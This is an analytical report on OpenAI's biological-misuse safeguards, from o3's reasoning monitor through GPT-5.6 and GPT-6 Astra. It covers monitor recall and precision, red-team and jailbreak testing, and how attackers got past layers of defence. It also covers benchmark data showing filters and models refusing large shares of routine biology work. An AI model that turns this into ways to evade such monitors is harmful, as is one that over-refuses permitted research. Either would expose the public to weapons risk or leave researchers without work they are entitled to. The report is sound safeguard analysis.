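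Deploying the monitor with models below the High threshold may also have been an easier test than deploying it with a model rated High. A person who wants a weapon has less reason to spend weeks attacking a model that can't help much, so the monitor may have had little testing against the kind of determined user it will have to stop later.

There is also a case for early safeguards even if nobody makes a mistake. Capability increases gradually, and a model just below High is nearly as useful to a novice as one just above it. A rule that requires every safeguard above the threshold and none below it is easy to administer, but the danger doesn't jump at that point. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. If someone had found a technique in June 2025 that made o3 much better at guiding novices, the monitor would already have been running.

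Safeguards added this early can block legitimate users, and they protect less if people can get the same answers elsewhere. This is a real objection to blocking broadly on a weak model, but it applies less to o3, which outperformed other models on expert virology questions when it came out.

### Safeguards that OpenAI could withdraw

The framework's limits on relaxing a High model's safeguards didn't apply to o3, so OpenAI could have switched off o3's monitor for any reason without telling anyone. If a rival releases a High model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax the safeguards on its own High models, but only if it can rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

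OpenAI would have had a motive, because a reasoning monitor uses a lot of computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that the separate system it uses to monitor models during training and testing needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew the monitor. In June 2025, OpenAI described biological monitoring across all its products with frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, still lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's main protections. Announcing the monitor in a system card also made it awkward to remove, and OpenAI would have saved little by dismantling it because it expected to need the same system for its next models.

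OpenAI seems more likely to weaken the monitor quietly than to remove it. If the monitor annoys too many customers, staff can raise the confidence it needs before it blocks an answer. Recall would fall, but the monitor would still be "in place", and articles would keep citing the 98.7% figure after it had stopped being accurate. OpenAI did not commit to publishing an updated figure for o3. For a High model, it promises to review whether its safeguards are still sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. It had never judged whether o3's safeguards were sufficient, so it had no such judgment to review.

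Required safeguards aren't permanent either, because OpenAI wrote the framework and can rewrite it. But it would have to do that in public and for every model at once, which is harder than adjusting a setting on one model.

### The missing standard

The monitor had no required score, so no test result would have counted as a failure. OpenAI could have measured a recall of 80% and published that number without delaying o3's release.

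However, requiring the full High procedure for every voluntary safeguard would probably backfire. A company that has to write a Safeguards Report whenever it adds a monitor has a reason not to add one, or to add one without disclosing it. An imperfect monitor with one published test is better than no monitor, and critics who treat the two as equally bad give developers less reason to add one.

OpenAI could easily have answered most of this objection by publishing a requirement of the kind the UK AI Security Institute recommends, without making the release depend on meeting it.

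### Whether a monitor excuses a late ruling

The monitor may also make it easier to put off calling a model High. SAG's members know that the safeguards are there, and if a rating below High turns out to be wrong, the company can say it had protected users all along. In the simple model above, the monitor lowers $m$, but this complacency would raise $p$.

For the monitor to do more harm than good in this way, it would have to raise $p$, the chance of a mistaken ruling, by a factor of more than $1/m$, where $m$ is the share of serious attempts the safeguards let through. If they let through one in five, $p$ would have to rise more than fivefold, for example from 10% to over 50%, which is hard to believe. But if they let through half, $p$ would only have to double. So the worry is most serious when the safeguards are mediocre but people think they are good, which could happen if the tests omit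 adaptive attacks.

OpenAI measures capability without refusals and assesses safeguards separately, which offers some protection against a monitor influencing the capability rating. But SAG makes a holistic judgement with no published score for High, so outsiders couldn't tell if a monitor had influenced it. There is no evidence that this happened with o3.

Having safeguards early can also make a company more willing to rate a model High. A High rating is most disruptive for a company that has no safeguards ready. OpenAI acknowledged in June that its rules for High models could mean delaying a release, limiting who can use the model or turning off features. A company with a working monitor has less to lose by rating cautiously. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology three months after it released o3, which fits this explanation. One case doesn't prove it, but it is better evidence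 than there is for the complacency argument.

### How much High itself would have guaranteed

All of this assumes that the duties at High are much more demanding than what OpenAI did voluntarily. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz both doubt that, for somewhat different reasons.

Stein-Perlman finds the biological threshold too vague, because OpenAI doesn't say whether a High model would enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. Whether o3 counts as High could depend on the answer. If High means that most novices succeed, the later laboratory trial shows fairly clearly that o3 was below it. If High means that one in ten thousand succeeds, a trial with 77 AI users was too small to detect the effect, even though a hundred out of a million novices would be able to make a weapon.

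Mowshowitz disagrees about the threshold. He thinks the biological and chemical definitions are stronger and make more sense in version 2. The two views are compatible, since OpenAI made it clearer what kind of help counts as High but still didn't say how many people that help has to work for.

The two critics are closer on safeguards. Stein-Perlman considers OpenAI's suggested measures against misuse reasonable, apart from the missing level of assurance. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk is too general to guide action, since it would be correct for any dangerous capability at any level. Mowshowitz considers the suggested safeguards inadequate. He calls the framework a "trust us" document because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can revise the rules. He credits the company for being open about this and for promising to start on safeguards before a model needs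 them.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, says the update introduced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The update did make the procedure stricter. Staff have to set a score that each safeguard must reach, and the Safety Advisory Group has to be "confident" in the result before it recommends deployment. But the standard is almost as open as before, because OpenAI chooses the scores itself and doesn't say what level of remaining risk would be too high.

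If the critics are right, a High ruling for o3 would have made less difference than the first table suggests. It would mainly have forced named people to write down why they thought the safeguards were adequate, without guaranteeing that the monitor worked. Those written reasons would still have been valuable. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendations on both capability and safeguards, and raise concerns if they think the company has broken its policy. An employee who doubted o3's monitor could have asked to see the capability ruling, but there was no required finding on safeguards to challenge.

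### The rules since o3

Version 2 still governs OpenAI's releases. When OpenAI assessed Astra in 2026, it applied version 2's definition of Critical in cybersecurity almost word for word. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, Critical under the same system, up from High for its predecessor. OpenAI had said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a version 3.

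In May 2026, however, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sorts models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities into three tiers.

| Tier | What the model can do | Nearest level in version 2 |
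|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives minimal advantage over public information, or a little help to experts | Below High |
| 2 | Gives novices meaningful help, relative to 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats | High |
| 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full production cycle without human intervention | Critical |

Models below High therefore have a label again, though it covers roughly the range OpenAI used to split into Low and Medium. Based on SAG's ruling, o3 would belong in Tier 1.

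OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include troubleshooting common failures without prompting and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, the two kinds of help it had singled out as risky in June 2025. OpenAI therefore places some of the material it most wants to withhold from the public below the level at which version 2 requires safeguards. This is probably the best justification for the o3 monitor in any of the company's documents, though OpenAI doesn't present it as one.

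Under the new framework, OpenAI says it fits safeguards to a model's capability and how it deploys the model, rather than assigning them by tier, and won't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI documents why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. If this had applied to o3, OpenAI would have had to write down whether it was relying on the model's limits, on the monitor or on both. OpenAI may also have outside experts stress-test the safeguards of models that are only approaching a new tier, but the framework doesn't require it.

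The definition of harm is also much broader. It includes a model's contribution to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which is far below the scale that version 2 covers. Under this definition, a Tier 1 model could need a monitor to be acceptable, because a model that can't help a novice cause a catastrophe on that scale might still help one kill 60 people. But OpenAI doesn't put a number on "acceptable", so Stein-Perlman's complaint about version 2 also applies here.

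OpenAI also now describes building a safety margin into the rating. It includes "appropriate safety margins" when it assesses remaining risk, and it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities. For o3, SAG assessed whether the model had reached High, not whether it could rule High out. Ruling out High would have been much harder with four sets of written questions that OpenAI itself considered a lower bound.

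## How biological monitoring changed for models treated as High

On 18 June 2025, two months after releasing o3, OpenAI announced that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told Axios that these would include some of o3's successors. He worried more about people copying threats that experts already know well, which High covers, than about models inventing new ones. OpenAI gave no date, but the first such model came within a month.

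OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High as a precaution. The model belongs to the same family as o3 and can research a question across many websites, operate a browser, run code and read a user's files. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and it thought several recent improvements could together take a model over the threshold, even if each looked minor.

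### How little had changed since o3

ChatGPT agent did not do much better than o3 on the four sets of written questions OpenAI used in April. It scored no higher than earlier models on virology, and on tacit knowledge it fell between the same two expert baselines as o3. It had the best score on ProtocolQA, the test about faulty laboratory protocols, but was below the median expert.

OpenAI also revised o3's result on that test. In April, the helpful-only o3 with web browsing had scored 43%, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI did more to remove contamination (cases where a model may have found the answers online), the score fell below the expert median. So o3's strongest ProtocolQA result was probably inflated, which slightly strengthens the case for the April ruling.

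The new evidence came mostly from experts who used ChatGPT agent. Eight people from SecureBio found it better than o3 at tasks that depend on gathering many sources and roughly as good at other tasks. On ten very hard questions they chose because each requires a thorough literature search, ChatGPT agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other specialists spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, and that its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced person back by months. They saw the real threat as a resourceful novice who keeps trying.

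OpenAI did not report this kind of in-depth analysis for o3. The analysis shows a real gain in literature research, but not that the model had crossed the High threshold, and OpenAI didn't claim that it had.

In August 2025, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". But in SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI summarised in the GPT-5 system card, the helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3 were broadly similar in biological capability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the ordinary version of gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%. On OpenAI's own tacit-knowledge questions, o3 still had the best score.

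OpenAI therefore treated a model as High even though it was about as capable in biology as one it had placed below High less than four months earlier. Most of the change must have been in how OpenAI made the decision. In April, OpenAI kept o3 below the threshold because it lacked proof that the model was High, but by July and August it no longer required such proof. Under the later approach, OpenAI would probably have treated o3 as High too. It never revised its decision on o3, and the web version of the o3 card still places the model below High, even though OpenAI added material to the card in April 2026.

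### Precaution in the rating

As a precaution, OpenAI gave o3 extra safeguards while keeping its rating below High, and rated ChatGPT agent High. The High rating brought a formal process in which OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report, SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI published a summary of the report.

Under the second approach, readers can't tell from the "High" label alone whether a model can help novices build a weapon or whether OpenAI just can't rule that out. But the approach produced far more public information about the monitor.

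### From a user's message to a blocked answer

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It also monitored the model with a two-stage system.

The first stage is a fast classifier that decides only whether a piece of content is about biology, not whether it is dangerous. Only content about biology goes to the second stage.

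The second stage is a reasoning model. It works out which part of OpenAI's written taxonomy of biological threats a response belongs to, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it. The taxonomy's three most important categories are:

- biological weaponisation, meaning help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use
- high-risk dual use, meaning help that would give someone a real advantage in designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for a good purpose such as a vaccine
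- low-risk dual use, meaning general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do the laboratory work

The system runs on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. In each turn of a conversation, it scans the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools and the final output, so a dangerous request can trigger a block before the model answers.

If the student in the earlier example asked why a virus culture kept failing, the classifier would recognise the question as biology and pass it to the monitor. If the model explained in general terms why cultures fail, the monitor would probably class the answer as low risk and let it through. If the model gave exact instructions for fixing the culture, the monitor should class the answer as high risk and block it, even if the student meant no harm, because the instructions would help someone grow a virus.

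The ChatGPT agent system card specifies whether the monitor covers every conversation and whether a smaller classifier decides what the monitor reviews, which OpenAI had left unclear for o3. OpenAI's category is "Biological and Chemical", but the classifier detects biology-related content and the published taxonomy covers biological threats. OpenAI did not describe an equivalent for chemical weapons.

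### Why 83.8% is not a fall from 98.7%

OpenAI published recall for both stages and, for the first time, precision.

| Stage | What it has to pick out | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology, from all other content | A sample representing real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation and high-risk dual use, from other biology | Deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

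The monitor's 83.8% and the 98.7% for o3 come from tests that selected their examples differently. OpenAI built the new test partly from successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The rest included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, which biology experts had labelled by hand. The o3 test used 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe, whether or not they were hard for a monitor to catch.

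The unit was probably different as well. OpenAI counted whole conversations for o3, while the later test used individual prompts and responses. Suppose a monitor catches 83.8% of harmful responses, a conversation contains three of them, and the errors are independent. The chance that the monitor catches at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.838)^3 \approx 99.6\%.$$

The same monitor could score in the eighties on one kind of test and above 99% on the other, so the two numbers don't show whether OpenAI's monitoring got better or worse between April and July.

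The recall of the whole system is probably higher than the roughly 80% obtained by multiplying the two stages' recall. Multiplying them would be right only if the classifier missed dangerous biology as often as biology in general, and a detailed protocol for growing a pathogen is presumably easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about yeast. Anything the classifier misses never reaches the monitor. OpenAI set the classifier's sensitivity to catch at least 95% of biology, which is the nearest thing in the card to a pass mark, but gave no pass mark for the monitor.

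OpenAI wastes only a little computing power when the classifier wrongly sends a conversation about cooking to the monitor, but a mistaken flag from the monitor means a user loses an answer. About a third of the monitor's flags in the test were mistaken, and if half of the test examples were harmful, it flagged roughly 46% of the harmless ones. Those examples were hard cases, so the rate for ordinary biology should be much lower. OpenAI acknowledged that it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

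OpenAI published the number of conversations in the o3 test, so outsiders could calculate a margin of error for that result. It didn't publish the number of examples behind the 83.8%.

### What OpenAI disclosed about testing

The card for ChatGPT agent also reports how often the model itself, without the monitor, gave a safe answer to difficult biological prompts. OpenAI used the same two sets of prompts for GPT-5 and added results for o3.

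| Model | Treatment in biology | Safe answers to red-teamers' prompts | Safe answers to difficult prompts resembling real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Below High | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| o3 | Below High | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | High | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | High | 92.1% | 95.7% |

OpenAI left these biology-specific refusal results out of the o3 card. o3's output had been safe at least 97% of the time on general jailbreak tests, but it was unsafe about one time in six on biology prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs. OpenAI selected those prompts to be hard, so the result doesn't estimate how often o3 is unsafe in ordinary use, but o3 evidently did produce unsafe output that the monitor needed to catch.

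For ChatGPT agent, 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs tried to get past the combined defences of the model and an early version of the monitoring. They made 179 submissions, including 25 complaints that the model had been too cautious. OpenAI found that 16 submissions exceeded its internal risk thresholds, and before the release it either fixed the problem or decided that the content was allowed. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the system for another 40 hours and found three weaknesses that let it get past some of the defences but not all. It warned that relying heavily on monitoring could create a single point of failure, but judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

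The UK AI Security Institute had more access than any outside attacker would, including to OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' chains of thought. It found seven universal attacks over four rounds, and OpenAI patched them. In its later public account of this work, OpenAI named only ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. According to the July card, however, the institute did its early testing on o3 with an earlier version of the safeguards, and the seven attacks were "later reproducible" in early versions of ChatGPT agent.

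This is the closest thing to an outside result on o3's safeguards. It suggests that experts with inside information could defeat them with methods that worked across many requests. A test on 309 fixed conversations could not have shown this. OpenAI did not specify whether the "earlier version" was the one it had deployed with o3 in April, so the result may not apply to the deployed safeguards.

OpenAI tested enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal review process. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all. This is good evidence that the steps from flagging to banning work together. But because all the traffic came from red-teamers, the test couldn't measure how often the process would ban an innocent biologist. OpenAI also did not report how long the bans took.

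OpenAI also ran a small study of whether the safeguarded product helped novices. People without a biology background took hour-long quizzes about two known biological threats, using either ChatGPT agent or ordinary resources such as search engines. On one quiz, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. Based on OpenAI's published intervals, the effect on the first quiz could range from about 3 points worse to 15 points better.

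OpenAI used this study to argue that a person was unlikely to gain much by collecting harmless-looking details bit by bit. The study supports that claim only weakly, because OpenAI designed it to detect only a large effect and assumes in its threat model that an attacker would keep probing for weeks or months, far longer than the hour studied.

The card ends with the risks that OpenAI thought remained:

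- Someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. OpenAI expected this to be difficult, and set up a bounty for people who report such jailbreaks and a team to fix them.
- Experts disagree about where the line on dual-use topics should be, so the policy itself might let through something it shouldn't.
- Forbidden content might appear briefly in a summary of the model's reasoning before the system blocks the final answer. OpenAI thought such summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm.

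OpenAI did not give a numerical limit for how much risk could remain after these safeguards. A month earlier, Heidecke had said that even 99% would not be good enough. If OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent met that standard, it did so through refusals, monitoring and bans together, and OpenAI did not publish a figure for their combined effect.

### GPT-5 and the API

OpenAI used the same two monitoring models for gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. It did not retest the monitoring models and instead reprinted the recall figures from July. Reusing the monitor is reasonable because the classifier and the taxonomy don't depend on which model wrote an answer. But a new model may phrase dangerous answers differently, and a test on older examples would not reveal that.

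The main change was in the API, where OpenAI was offering a model treated as High for the first time. Developers could now attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI could act against one person without cutting off everyone using the same app. If OpenAI saw repeated harmful requests from an app, it would recommend the identifier, and it might withdraw access from a developer who declined. For a flagged user, the system could withhold the whole answer until the monitor had checked it. In other cases, the monitor might run while the model was writing and interrupt it. OpenAI also screened the output of customers for whom it keeps no data. It had not explained any of these measures for o3.

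Outside attackers gave the monitor a harder test than OpenAI's own. They made 28,367 attempts to get dangerous biological answers on a public platform run by the company Gray Swan and produced 277 good jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and checked ten of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI decided that the other two were not really harmful.

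This is the nearest later equivalent of the o3 figure, because it measures what the monitor catches after an attack on the model succeeds. If the two exceptions were harmless, the monitor caught 58 out of 58. With a sample that small, true recall could still be as low as about 94%, and examples of the same type of jailbreak are hardly independent. The attackers were also blocked once every four messages on average, so someone who kept trying would have given OpenAI plenty of warning.

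The UK institute nevertheless found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak when it published the card, and argued that anyone developing the same attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and Luna) to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, limiting the preview at the US government's request. It treated all three models as High in biology. It published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the general release on 9 July.

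Sol and Terra also have an activation classifier, a monitor that tracks patterns in the numbers inside the model while it is writing, instead of reading the finished text. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and blocks the answer if it is. Pausing only suspicious answers helps keep users from reading dangerous content before it has been checked, without delaying every answer.

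OpenAI also addressed two weaknesses in the earlier design. Automated systems now look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which should help against people who spread a project over many harmless-looking questions. OpenAI also now trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused about 1% of harmless requests involving advanced biology, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for GPT-5.4. Its share of safe answers to the most severe prompts fell slightly, from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3%. These results exclude the monitors, which now have slightly more unsafe answers to catch. The change seems a good trade for most biologists, provided the monitors are more precise than the refusals they replace.

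SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives less favourable results from an outside test. SecureBio gave Sol a set of biological prompts after the limited release. Sol responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. Part of the gap with OpenAI's 94.3% may come from the scoring, because OpenAI counts a vague, harmless answer to a dangerous question as safe, while SecureBio measures refusals. The two organisations may also disagree about which prompts are high-risk. These differences seem unlikely to account for all of the high-risk prompts that Sol did not refuse.

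OpenAI has begun preparing for its Critical threshold. It wrote six new tasks based on novel threats, and its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from red-teamers who attempted them. That figure can't be compared with 98.7% or 83.8% because all three come from different tests. In August, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna with the same safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and a shorter *Safety overview* (2026). The overview is mostly about cybersecurity and misaligned behaviour and does not describe biological monitoring. But OpenAI reports in it that Astra can become more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, and refuse a wider range of their dual-use requests. If OpenAI applies this to biology, it has a response between blocking one answer and banning an account. A researcher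 flagged by mistake would get less detailed answers but could keep working.

OpenAI has also retired o3. In an undated notice on the o3 and o4-mini system card's web page, OpenAI describes the system as "no longer in production" and directs readers to the current card. The April 2025 recall figure is the only one OpenAI has published for o3's monitor.

### Exceptions for vetted researchers

A monitor that blocks detailed help with growing viruses will also block vaccine researchers, and greater accuracy can't fix this because the policy covers their work. OpenAI's answer is to apply a different policy to some of them. In June 2025, it said it was developing rules for giving vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models". The ChatGPT agent card describes a planned trusted access programme that would give approved customers in areas such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use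 questions while still blocking help with weapons. OpenAI planned the same for GPT-5, calling it the Life Science Research Special Access Program.

According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. OpenAI has also offered to pay for trusted developers' access to the model if they work on early detection, screening and other defences against pandemics.

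OpenAI announced no programme for vetting customers for o3. Vetting reduces how much a strict monitor obstructs legitimate work, but safety then depends partly on how well each approved laboratory controls who uses the model, which OpenAI lists among the remaining risks. A student or a small company without a biosafety office may also find it hard to qualify.

### What monitoring costs ordinary research

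The best public measure of how much these safeguards hinder everyone else is *BioSecBench-Refusal*, from July 2026. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks for AI agents. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 are fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. The researchers ran every task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. They separated refusals by the model from refusals by the company's filter, which cuts off the request.

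OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks. The model itself declined another 4%, or about one in fifteen of the tasks that got past the filter. Monitoring, rather than the model's training, therefore accounts for nearly all of the refusals on this kind of work. Across all 16 combinations, the share of routine tasks refused ranged from 7% to 74%.

The filter gave little protection against the hidden hazards. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok refused about 13% of those tasks. When the researchers instead asked the models to judge whether a task was acceptable, the figure rose to between 14.5% and 19.6%. The same question also made GPT-5.5 refuse more legitimate work. It turned down 20% of the routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked.

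The researchers recognised OpenAI's filter by the message about "limited access to this content for safety reasons". The forum user received the same notice after asking for a DNA-sequencing protocol, so a filter, not the model, probably blocked that request.

The 40% rate comes from routine tasks that the researchers chose for their alarming vocabulary, such as work on toxins and pathogens, so it doesn't represent biology in general. The researchers don't regard the tasks as perfectly safe. Some would fall under OpenAI's definition of high-risk dual use, and blocking those is consistent with the policy. An agent also takes many steps, and a block at any one of them can end the task. These factors help explain why SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol handled 99% of safe prompts correctly, though SecureBio was also testing a later model.

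The hidden-hazard result has a similar limitation. The specialists wrote those tasks to avoid words that a filter might detect, so a low refusal rate was likely. Real attackers may be less careful or make openly dangerous requests. The filter also stopped so many tasks that the researchers had few chances to observe how the models would respond on their own. They released only two of the 107 tasks, for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

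No one ran these tasks on o3. The closest comparison is Mahato's test, in which o4-mini had no provider-side refusals on 181 legitimate biology questions. Those were single questions, not agent tasks, so comparing zero with 40% exaggerates the change. But the direction of the change is consistent with OpenAI's statements that, once it treated its models as High, it chose to block more harmless biology in order to miss less of the dangerous kind.
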